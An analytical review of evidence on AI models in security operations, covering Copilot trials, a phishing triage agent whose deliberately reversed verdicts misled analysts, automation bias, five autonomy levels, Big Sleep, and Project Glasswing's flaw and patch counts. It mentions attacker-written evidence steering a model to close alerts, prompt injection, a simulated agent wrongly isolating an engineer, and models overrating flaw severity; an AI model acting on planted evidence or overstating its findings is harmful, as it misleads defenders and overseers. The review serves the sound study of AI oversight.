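In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) tested Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security staff, on 149 novices in late 2023 and 147 security professionals that winter. The participants investigated a simulated ransomware attack and a simulated email fraud with Microsoft's ordinary security software, and a randomly chosen half also had Copilot. Both groups answered multiple-choice questions about the attacker's scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary. Because of the random assignment, a consistent difference between the groups is good evidence of the tool's effect.

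Novices averaged 9.67 points out of 15 with Copilot and 7.15 without it, a gain of 35%. Professionals gained only 7%, from 9.07 to 9.74, and clearly improved only on the questions about scripts. Novices with Copilot slightly outscored professionals without it, although the professionals didn't have their usual tools.

Professionals with Copilot were 23% faster and novices 26% faster, but these figures compare their times with an estimate of how long unaided participants would have needed to be equally accurate. Users' impressions of time saved are poor evidence. Novices thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the unaided group took only 5 minutes longer, partly because many of them gave up.

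Professionals with Copilot included an average of 6.95 of 15 key facts in their written summaries, compared with 4.67 without it. But they could paste in Copilot's own summary, and the language model that marked the work counted key facts without checking for unsupported claims, so invented facts would not have lowered the content score.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports similar gains among 181 freelance administrators who diagnosed sign-in failures and problems with device policies. Those with Copilot were 34.5% more accurate and took 29.8% less time, again after an adjustment for accuracy. Most of the gain in accuracy came from written answers, and the gain on multiple-choice questions was small enough to be due to chance. These tasks matter for security, but none involved deciding whether an attack was under way.

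Microsoft ran these trials, sells the product, and calls the results for professionals "astounding" in its publicity. Random assignment protects against some kinds of bias, but not against choosing tasks that suit the tool. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks closely matched what Copilot can do and that real work would match it less well.

### Speed in live operations

Results from a trial with invented incidents may not hold in a working SOC. The simplest way to study a working SOC is to compare its results before and after it adopts a tool. If a team's average time to resolve an incident falls from 100 minutes to 80, the tool may have helped, or the incidents may have become easier. Difference-in-differences compares this change with the change in a similar team without the tool over the same period. If the second team went from 100 minutes to 90, the first team's extra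 improvement is only about 11%.

Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, used this method on 95,522 incidents from 89 organisations that had adopted Copilot and 88 similar ones that had not. Adopters resolved incidents 3% more slowly in the first month after adoption, 13% faster in the second and 30% faster from the third. Only the last result was statistically significant, by a narrow margin.

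Matching organisations by industry, country and size can't remove every difference between them. Bono and colleagues point out that an organisation might buy Copilot because its security budget has grown, and spend some of the increase on more analysts. They also left out incidents that took more than 12 hours to resolve. They measured speed without checking whether the analysts reached the right conclusion, so a team that had started to dismiss real attacks too readily would also have looked faster.

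### What analysts use models for

Logs from a working SOC give a better idea of how analysts use a model when nobody sets them a task. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 requests that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% concerned computer commands, typically asking what one does. Another 22% asked for help with writing, and 11% concerned code. According to Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4*, only 4% asked for a direct answer.

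Singh and colleagues conclude that the analysts kept the important decisions for themselves. This may be partly due to how eSentire set up the trial. GPT-4 had no access to the company's security systems, and the rules prohibited analysts from giving it confidential data, so they could hardly have asked it to judge a whole incident. The study also didn't assess whether GPT-4's answers were right. If GPT-4 explains a command badly, an analyst who keeps the final decision can still get it wrong.

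More recent interviews suggest practitioners are aware of this risk. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people working in SOCs at 17 organisations. Most liked using language models for reports and other repetitive work, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. As they delegated more to models, they worried less about false alarms and more about attacks going unnoticed because people trusted the model too much. They still expected to adopt the technology, and felt competition left them little choice.

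Banstola, Irving and colleagues (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026) spent more than a year building an AI companion with analysts in a security operations centre. They report that the more the analysts shaped its behaviour, the more comfortable they became trusting its output, and that this improved productivity. Comfort alone doesn't show that analysts trust the tool in the right cases, because familiarity may teach them where it is weak but may also make them check it less.

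### When the model gives a wrong verdict

Another Microsoft trial provides the best evidence on whether analysts catch a model's mistakes. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) asked 167 security analysts to judge 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the triage agent's verdicts and explanations, and a control group worked without them. A third group got the emails in the agent's order, with flagged emails at the top, but didn't know an agent was involved.

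The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes by reversing its verdict on some emails and attaching a plausible explanation. Each analyst's queue contained one attack marked harmless and one harmless email marked malicious.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Judged correctly by analysts who saw the verdict | Judged correctly by unaided analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
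| Malicious | Harmless | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 46% | 52% |

A wrong "harmless" verdict from the agent raised the share of attacks that analysts missed from 17% to 46%, while a wrong "malicious" verdict had no clear effect. Bono fairly concludes that analysts did not "rubber stamp" the agent's malicious verdicts, but they often accepted its wrong "harmless" ones.

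The analysts had some reason to trust a "harmless" verdict because, according to the instructions, 95% of these verdicts were correct. In a batch of 20 emails that the agent calls harmless, one of which is an attack, showing analysts the verdicts would prevent about four false alarms and cause about 0.3 extra missed attacks. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack does. If the agent made mistakes more often, the trade-off would get worse, and the analysts might not notice.

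The actual product closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono supports this policy, arguing that analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. But the benefit of a review depends on how many attacks the agent misses. Bono's more cautious estimates assume that it catches 80% of attacks. At that rate, if analysts see only the flagged emails and confirm 88% of the real attacks among them, the SOC catches about 70% of all attacks. Also reviewing the other emails would raise this to about 81% if analysts can see the agent's verdicts, and to about 87% if the verdicts are hidden. If the agent misses only 2% of attacks, a second review would catch at most another 2%, which may not justify the time.

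In Bono's headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. This assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. The figure falls to 3.1 if the agent has 80% precision and recall and a fifth of the emails are malicious. Most of the gain comes from analysts not having to read the emails that the agent closes.

The artificial mistakes may also make unaided analysts look better than they would be in practice. Bono reversed the agent's verdicts on attacks it had recognised. An attack that really fools the agent may look harmless to people too, so unaided analysts might miss more than 17% of such attacks.

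People who know less about security also accept confident mistakes. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 34 participants judged emails and 24 judged records of network traffic, with and without a language model. With the model's help, participants raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer attacks in network traffic. But they accepted the model's answers more readily when it sounded confident, whether or not the answers were right. Each person judged only four or six examples, and the models are now old, so the study is better evidence about how people respond to confidence than about how much a current model would help them.

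### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. Ghanem cites research that found automation bias in both experts and novices, and that training did little to remove it. The bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

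A reviewer who sees the model's verdict first is no longer an independent check. If an agent misses 20% of attacks, the miss rates in Bono's trial imply that about 3.4% of all attacks would get past both the agent and an unaided analyst, compared with about 9.2% if the analyst saw the verdict first. The rate rises because the analysts' mistakes now tend to coincide with the agent's, not because the analysts are less skilled.

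Ghanem therefore recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before the software shows them the model's. *Trusting the Tool* says that such "cognitive forcing" methods reduce over-reliance. However, the analyst then has to do the work that the model was supposed to save, so a SOC could reserve the method for serious decisions and a random sample of the rest.

Better explanations are a less reliable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but can also reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display of an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. In a SOC, that added confidence could be harmful if it leads analysts to check less.

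A SOC can measure whether its reviewers are really checking the model's verdicts by adding known attacks to the queue and counting how many they catch. Ghanem also suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the model with how often it is wrong. If a model gets 5% of its verdicts wrong and a reviewer approves all 400 verdicts in a week, about 20 errors have probably got through.

Replacing the human reviewer with a second model doesn't avoid the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested models that judge another agent's work and can inspect its files and actions. A plainly worded hint about the verdict made every model tested abandon a substantial number of correct judgements. The commercial models changed their verdicts more often when they investigated more. The hint also corrected about 30% of the mistakes the models would otherwise have made, so hiding all earlier verdicts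 would lose some useful information.

### The case against relying on people

Human reviewers make many mistakes even without automation bias. The unaided analysts in Bono's trial caught 79% of malicious emails, and only 42% of the emails they flagged were malicious. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 unaided participants each judged 146 emails and labelled 25.3% of the phishing emails legitimate. Begimher and colleagues estimate from SOC records that analysts detect 85–90% of real attacks, and so miss 10–15%. A model that misses 10% of attacks may therefore do better than the people it replaces, especially if they have too many alerts to read carefully.

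Human approval can also be too slow to stop an intruder who is already copying files, and Ghanem argues that a required approval that is too slow to be useful will eventually be removed. He also predicts that when there are many decisions, auditing a sample of a well-restricted model's actions will catch more errors than asking a person to approve each one. He presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing, but it is plausible because a person who approves hundreds of actions a day is unlikely to examine them all.

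*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) suggests that responding faster can mean containing fewer attacks. It simulated different ways to respond to a model's verdicts on 73 attacks. Sending every alert to a person contained 32 attacks, in a median time of 28.7 minutes. In the automatic version, the model isolated the affected machine or account when it was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed the alert if it judged the activity harmless, and sent the rest to a person. This took a median of 8.9 minutes and cut human reviews from 76 a day to six, but contained only 17 attacks.

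The automatic version also got two of its 16 daily actions wrong, for example by isolating an engineer who was working on an incident. Raising the required confidence to 95% reduced this only to 1.3 of 14. These results come from a simulation with assumed human delays, and the two medians cover different sets of attacks. Still, much of the loss came from alerts that the model closed. A SOC could let a model isolate machines but not close alerts, which might keep much of the speed and lose fewer attacks, though the simulation did not test this.

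### Five levels of autonomy

Ghanem takes this approach, using five levels to limit the model's authority for each kind of action. These differ from the four levels in Shahriar and colleagues' survey, so "level 3" means something different in each.

| Ghanem's level | What the model may do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Supply information | Performs the action |
| L1, advisory | Propose an action | Decides and acts |
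| L2, approved | Prepare the action and carry it out after approval | Approves each action |
| L3, bounded | Act alone within limits set in advance | Sets the limits, can stop the model, and audits a sample |
| L4, full | Act alone | Learns of the action afterwards, if at all |

Five criteria determine the highest level for an action:

- **Consequence:** how much harm a wrong action would do.
- **Reversibility:** whether and how quickly someone can undo it. Ghanem considers this the most important criterion.
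- **Time available:** whether a competent person could review the action before it is too late.
- **Verifiability:** whether a check that is independent of the model can confirm that the action is right.
- **Exposure to attackers:** whether an attacker can influence the information on which the model acts.

L4 requires that an action have minor consequences, fast and automatic reversal, a strong independent check and low exposure to attackers. L3 is allowed if an action fails only one of those conditions, or if there is too little time for human review and the action is either reversible or easy to verify. Actions that are harmful or hard to reverse belong at L2 when there is time for an informed review. L1 is for actions that are hard to verify and either have serious consequences or depend on information that an attacker can influence.

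Some decisions always belong to people, including changing the model's limits, accepting remaining risks and disabling a security control. Ghanem wants a named person to answer for what the model does at every level, even L4. That person doesn't have to approve individual actions, but must have the authority to change the limits or stop the model.

The conditions can conflict. An action may be hard to verify and exposed to attackers, which points to L1, but also urgent and reversible, which points to L3. Ghanem gives no general rule for such conflicts and leaves each organisation to decide what counts as "high" or "low", so two careful organisations could reach different answers about the same action.

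### Closing an alert, isolating a laptop and deploying a patch

Ghanem's own list of examples covers the isolation of a production machine and the deployment of a patch, but not the closing of an alert. Applying his criteria to all three gives this result:

| | Closing an alert | Isolating a laptop | Deploying a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if wrong | An intruder may stay undetected | An employee can't work | The service may break, or the flaw may remain |
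| Reversible? | Yes, but only if someone notices | Yes, if automatic restoration works | Yes, if the old version can be restored |
| Time for review? | Usually | Often only minutes | Usually, but less during an attack |
| Independent check? | Rarely | Sometimes | Partly, through tests and fuzzers |
| Exposed to attackers? | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, for example through a false bug report |
| Highest level | Usually L1 | L3 with tested restoration, otherwise L2 | L3 with tests and automatic rollback, otherwise L2 |

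Closing an alert looks like the safest of the three because it changes nothing in the computer system, but it normally removes the alert from the queue that analysts check. Ghanem allows L4 for adding information to alerts, removing duplicates and ranking them, and says that alert triage can already justify more autonomy. Wrongly closing an alert is riskier than ranking it badly, because an analyst may still reach a badly ranked alert. An attacker may also have written the evidence that led the model to close the alert.

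L1 for every alert would be impractical in a large SOC. One compromise is to let the model close only alerts that ordinary software can verify, such as those caused by the company's own scheduled vulnerability scans. Auditing a random sample of the rest offers limited protection. If the model closes 1,000 alerts and two are real attacks, a sample of 50 has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them.

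Isolating a laptop is better suited to automatic action. An employee whose laptop is wrongly isolated will probably complain within minutes, and restoring the connection undoes most of the harm. The limits might let the model isolate up to five laptops an hour, bar it from isolating servers or the security team's own machines, and end each isolation after two hours unless a person extends it. The hourly cap also stops an attacker from tricking the model into disconnecting the whole company.

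Ghanem requires a fixed set of regression tests and automatic rollback for a patch, and recommends installing it on a few machines first. These measures protect well against a patch that breaks the service, because the failure is visible and can trigger the rollback, but less well against one that leaves the flaw in place, because the service keeps working normally. Le and colleagues and Shen and colleagues found many patches that stopped the original crash but left the flaw in place. A team could therefore let the model deploy a patch at L3 but have a person with better evidence decide whether to mark the flaw as fixed.

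### Official guidance and law

The most relevant official guidance on AI in cyber defence is still a draft. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (2025) on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST says it covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and stopping attacks that use AI. It builds on NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which is voluntary (Inside Privacy, *NIST publishes preliminary draft of cybersecurity framework profile for artificial intelligence*). NIST now calls the project the *Cyber SI Profile* and lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". Organisations can use the draft to plan their controls, but it does not legally require them to keep a person in charge of any action.

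NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks on AI systems, such as evasion and the poisoning of training data, and ways to mitigate them. It can help a security team decide what to test, but it doesn't specify how much authority a model should have.

Britain's NCSC gives more direct advice on authority. In its December 2025 guidance on prompt injection, it warned that the problem may never be fully solved and advised designers to use ordinary software to limit what a deceived model can do. This fits Ghanem's L3, where the limits must hold even if the model's judgement fails. Like NIST's documents, the guidance is not legally binding.

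The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties mainly on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and to resist manipulation through poisoned data or deceptive inputs. The Act also requires that people can oversee and stop them. Ghanem notes that it explicitly requires those people to be able to remain aware of automation bias.

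Many defending models probably fall outside these rules. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as a water or electricity supply, but Recital 55 excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A model that only looks for intruders in a water company's network would therefore not be high-risk on that ground, but one that also decides when to shut down a pump to prevent an accident might be. A security tool could still be high-risk on other grounds, for instance if an employer also used it to evaluate staff.

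Even for high-risk systems, the AI Act's main requirements don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation delaying them took effect on 27 July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Until then, and afterwards for most tools used only for cybersecurity, organisations can largely decide for themselves under the Act whether a model may close an alert without human review.

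## Records from systems in use

Only records from systems in use can show that a defending model has stopped real attacks, because benchmarks and trials test only whether it can. Companies have reported many flaws found by their models, but far fewer repairs. They have published little about prevented attacks beyond individual cases that they describe themselves.

### Four counts that are easy to confuse

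A headline about thousands of flaws found by AI could refer to flaws reported, confirmed, fixed, or fixed before an attacker used them. A flaw is reported when someone tells the software's maintainers about it, confirmed when someone verifies that it is real, and fixed when the maintainers release a patch. The number fixed before an attacker used them is the most relevant to prevention and the hardest to obtain, because it requires the date of the first attack as well as the date of the patch.

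Suppose a model scans a library's lending software and suspects ten flaws. The library reports all ten, and the supplier confirms six and patches four of them. If attackers were already exploiting one of those four, only three were fixed in time.

### Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw

The best-known claim of a prevented attack comes from Google. Its Big Sleep agent, built by the company's Project Zero and DeepMind teams, searches software for unknown flaws. In July 2025, Google's *A summer of security* announced that Big Sleep had discovered a critical flaw (CVE-2025-6965) in SQLite, a database that developers build into other programs. Google said that only attackers had known about the flaw, and it believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an effort to exploit a flaw in the wild.

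People did an important part of the work of finding the SQLite flaw. According to TechRepublic's *Google’s Big Sleep Foils Hackers by Spotting SQLite Flaw Before Exploit*, Google's threat analysts had seen signs that someone was preparing an exploit, but couldn't identify the flaw behind it. They passed those signs to Big Sleep, which then had much less to search than usual. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), names Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group as the finder, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". Google's announcement gave Big Sleep a larger role.

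Anyone can verify that the flaw existed and that SQLite version 3.50.2 fixed it. According to the maintainers' advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), an attacker who could already insert database commands into a program might make it read past the end of an array. The claim that an attack was close depends on Google's word. Google did not name the attackers, and it described the flaw both as "at risk of being exploited" and, much more strongly, as "imminently going to be used".

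If Google's account is right, this case is stronger evidence of a prevented attack than any count of flaws, because somebody already knew about the flaw and was preparing to use it. It is unclear how long the analysts would have needed without Big Sleep, or how many programs received the new version of SQLite before the attackers could act. Publishing a fix also shows other attackers where to look, so programs that didn't update may have been in more danger afterwards.

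### Project Glasswing's own figures

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 and gave its partners access to the model Claude Mythos Preview. In a progress report that May, Anthropic said that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75.

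Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before details become public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some repairs. Maintainers also had too much to do, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws that already had patches. With 455 of the 530 still open, the typical wait must have been longer.

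The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic's public ledger partly answers this objection by giving each finding a hash, a kind of fingerprint calculated from the full report, so that outsiders can later check that Anthropic hasn't changed the report. But a matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious.

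On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Patched before an attacker used the flaw | No figure |

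Anthropic sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers, without the outside firms' review, and only 1,862 through the firms, so not all the reported flaws were among the confirmed ones. As many as 4,100 confirmed findings may therefore have been waiting to be reported, though some of these were duplicates or flaws that no maintainer would bother to fix. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report everything it has confirmed.

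The reviewers and the maintainers also seem to disagree about severity. The outside firms gave 88% of the findings they reviewed for the ledger exactly the same severity as Claude had. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) instead compares Claude's ratings with those of maintainers. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The two comparisons cover different sets of flaws, but maintainers know how people use their software, and firms that see Claude's rating first may be inclined to accept it.

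### VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes

In November the security company VulnCheck published a much lower figure. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Patrick Garrity, counted 217 fixed flaws after seven months and called the result "a staggering failure". VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it too has a commercial interest in the subject.

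Garrity got the number from the ledger, which gives each finding a status. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries: 217 fixed, 4,866 reported but not marked as fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. On the same date, Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patched flaws, nearly three times as many as the ledger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic.

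The ledger may also list a flaw as fixed only some time after it is patched. It names the affected project only when the disclosure period ends, and in September Garrity could count the projects behind all 202 fixed entries. This suggests that an entry becomes "fixed" only once its details are public. If so, the other 412 patches exist, but Anthropic is keeping their details confidential while users update.

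The gap has existed from the start. In early June, Anthropic had 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws, while Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found only 27 entries marked as fixed.

| 2026 | Patched, according to the dashboard | Marked as fixed in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| June | 97 | 27 |
| September | 421 | 202 |
| November | 629 | 217 |

VulnCheck claims that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November, but the dashboard's total rose by 208 over the same period.

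Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a repair rate of about 0.6%, but most of those 37,966 findings are unchecked suspicions. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the total includes every distinct crash or hypothesis the models produced. Maintainers had patched 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. Even this figure may be slightly unfair, since more than half of the reported flaws were recorded after early September, which left less time to patch them.

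Anthropic's glossary defines duplicates as repeats of its own findings, but VulnCheck also treats them as a sign that other people found the same flaws while Anthropic waited. The concern about delay is still reasonable, because some withdrawn entries duplicate known issues and Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

VulnCheck's criticism of the 94.2% "true positive rate" is better founded. The rate covers only the 17% of findings that outside firms have reviewed, and it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers decline to fix. It shows that most of the models' findings are real bugs, but a maintainer may still have good reason to ignore one.

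The ledger leaves out flaws that Glasswing's partners find and fix in their own products, which may be most of the project's effect. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic claimed partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check these claims, and some of the verified flaws may not have been fixed.

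Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when his article appeared on 11 November. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still reported 629 confirmed patches, and said that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027. This could speed up repairs, but it would put more pressure on maintainers who already can't keep up.

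So 217 undercounts the repairs, but VulnCheck's broader criticism is largely right. Anthropic's own figures show that models find flaws much faster than people can check and fix them.

### Firefox, radare2 and a smaller pilot

Repairs go faster when the organisation that finds the flaws also employs the people who fix them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's May report. That was more than ten times the number it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. The 271 fixes are also more than VulnCheck counted for all the open-source projects in the ledger, so the ledger's fixed entries can't include all of Mozilla's repairs.

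In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) puts Mozilla's effort at roughly two months for more than 100 developers. The name is the pseudonym of the main developer of radare2, a tool for taking programs apart to see how they work. He maintains its million or more lines of code almost alone, as a hobby.

In October pancake signed radare2 up for OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Two weeks later he received 372 reports, each with steps to reproduce the flaw. He tested them all and spotted no false positives. If these reports were a fair sample, the true rate of false positives would probably be below 1%. He had used an OpenAI model to find and fix flaws earlier in the year, so the new scan also shows how many flaws one model can miss and another can find.

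His employer gave him time to work on the reports, and with help from several AI models he fixed about 200 in four days. The patches that came with the reports often needed reworking because they treated the symptom or left similar bugs nearby, much as Shen and colleagues found in their tests. Following up the reports increased the original 372 to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would need a redesign.

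GitHub and Microsoft tried filtering the findings before maintainers saw them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Even if there were only 2,000 raw findings, just about 5% became reports, which gives an idea of how much work maintainers would have to do without a filter. The rest weren't necessarily wrong, since a filter also removes duplicates and trivial bugs.

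Cornelißen runs a small scanning project that checks every finding before reporting it. He says that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 findings it reported, compared with 12% of Anthropic's. He is describing his own project, and maintainers can handle 120 reports across 15 projects far more easily than thousands. Still, the contrast suggests that the number of suspected flaws a scanner finds is a poor measure of its value.

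### From bad reports to too many reports

Before models became good at finding flaws, they made it easy to write convincing reports of flaws that didn't exist. Open-source projects suffered most because volunteers have to read the reports. In March 2026, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that popular projects used to get two or three reports a week, but that some were now getting hundreds at once, often from people who couldn't answer questions about the flaws they had reported (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026).

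The best-known case is curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. The project used to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, an arrangement called a bug bounty. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) says the project ended the payments and stopped taking reports through HackerOne, a platform for bug bounties. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, hoped this would remove the incentive to send AI-written junk, and expected the best researchers to keep reporting flaws without payment. A month later curl returned to HackerOne.

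The reports have improved since then. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that maintainers used to get "mostly slop" from language models and now get high-quality reports. It also says that models' success rate on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. The radare2 reports support this view, but curl's experience has been mixed.

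In May, Mythos produced five supposedly confirmed findings in curl. After hours of work, Stenberg's team concluded that one was a low-severity flaw, three were false positives and the fifth was a bug with no security consequences. Anthropic later sent 45 more reports, according to Poireault. VulnCheck says that, of the 34 published so far, curl had rejected 19 because they were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine undecided. The 19 rejected reports are 76% of the 25 that curl had decided on.

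This need not contradict Anthropic's 94.2%. *OSS Scanner* (2026) explains that projects in the scheme receive reports without human review, whereas the 94.2% applies to reviewed findings. Anthropic's reviewers also count real bugs that maintainers won't fix, while curl was judging whether each report described a vulnerability. The difference from radare2 is harder to explain. Other researchers may have removed most of the easy flaws from curl, or the two projects may define a vulnerability differently.

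Better reports can increase the burden on maintainers. A maintainer can dismiss an obviously invented flaw in minutes, but a real one needs a fix, a test and often a public advisory. Cornelißen notes that since 26 October 2026, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports. This saves the team from handling these reports in private, but it lets attackers read about these flaws before the team has fixed them.

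### When word of a flaw gets out early

Keeping a flaw secret normally gives maintainers time to prepare a fix, but that time can run out early. Anthropic warned in its May report that models like Mythos Preview greatly reduce the time and cost of finding and exploiting flaws, which makes any delay in patching more dangerous.

Suppose an AI-assisted audit finds a critical flaw in software that runs a million websites, and word of it leaks a week before the fix is ready. Even if the leak names only the affected component, attackers with a capable model can focus their search there. If they have a working exploit after three days, every site is exposed for the four days until the fix is released. If half the owners install it that day and the rest take a month, 500,000 sites stay exposed for another month.

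The maintainers could release the fix sooner by cutting their tests short, but a hurried patch is more likely to leave part of the flaw open or break the sites that install it. Site owners could limit access while they wait, but this would turn away some of their visitors.

In this imaginary case, the audit would deserve credit for finding the flaw first, but it would also have started the race to patch the flaw before attackers used it. Without the audit, the flaw might have stayed hidden for years, or an attacker might have found it and told no one. The total of fixes would include the flaw whether or not attackers had used it before the patch came out.

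### Few useful figures for alert handling

A claim that a model has closed a million alerts means little unless the reader knows how many were attacks. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) is one of the few articles to give a total. It covers about 16.9 million alerts from many companies and looks closely at the roughly 73,000 triggered by employees' own use of AI tools, such as when a programmer's coding agent opens a network connection.

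Of these alerts, 94.1% were harmless, 5.8% (about 4,200) revealed a genuine risk and 0.02% (15) were real attacks. These figures measure how common attacks are, not how well a model recognises them. The count of attacks includes only those the investigators recognised, so any they wrongly dismissed are counted as harmless.

AI tools can add to a SOC's workload. Alerts triggered by these tools rose by 685% between February and June 2026, because coding agents read passwords, open connections and download software much as intruders do, but they were still only 0.43% of all alerts. Microsoft's study of triage with Security Copilot in working SOCs covered a known number of incidents, but it measured speed and not whether the analysts were right.

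### Why prevented attacks are hard to count

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the defence. If a maintainer patches a flaw and no attack follows, the patch may have stopped one, or attackers may never have been interested. VulnCheck has found evidence of attacks on only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, one in Ghost, a publishing system for websites, and the other in Rejetto HTTP File Server. It argues that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but attacks would also be rare if the patches had worked.

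This rate is a poor basis for estimating how many attacks the repairs prevented. At 0.45%, attackers would have used about three of the 629 patched flaws. But the rate comes mostly from flaws that the public and the maintainers already know about, so it provides little evidence of how attackers would have used the same flaws in secret. Three flaws could also lead to three break-ins or 30,000, depending on how many people run the software.

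Old versions of software are another problem. In The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), Chainguard, a company that sells secured versions of open-source software, reports that many of the flaws its scanning programme finds affect only old versions that organisations still use. The maintainers had fixed the newest version, sometimes years earlier, without warning users to upgrade. A count of fixes would include these flaws even though many machines remain vulnerable.

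Companies also choose which successes to publish. Google announced the SQLite case but did not say how often its analysts had given Big Sleep similar clues without result. Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is more persuasive than a count of flaws because it concerns a specific attack with a known potential loss. But Anthropic does not name the bank or explain what the model contributed, and a clerk might have stopped the transfer anyway.

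Attackers can also change targets. Suppose there are 100 similar hospitals, and criminals would normally break into 20 of them a year. Half the hospitals adopt an AI defence, which stops four of the ten break-ins they would have suffered. The criminals break into four hospitals without the defence instead. A researcher would find six break-ins among the adopters and 14 among the others, and might conclude that the defence cuts break-ins by 57%. It actually cut the adopters' break-ins by 40% and left the total across all 100 hospitals at 20.

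### What a sound field comparison would need

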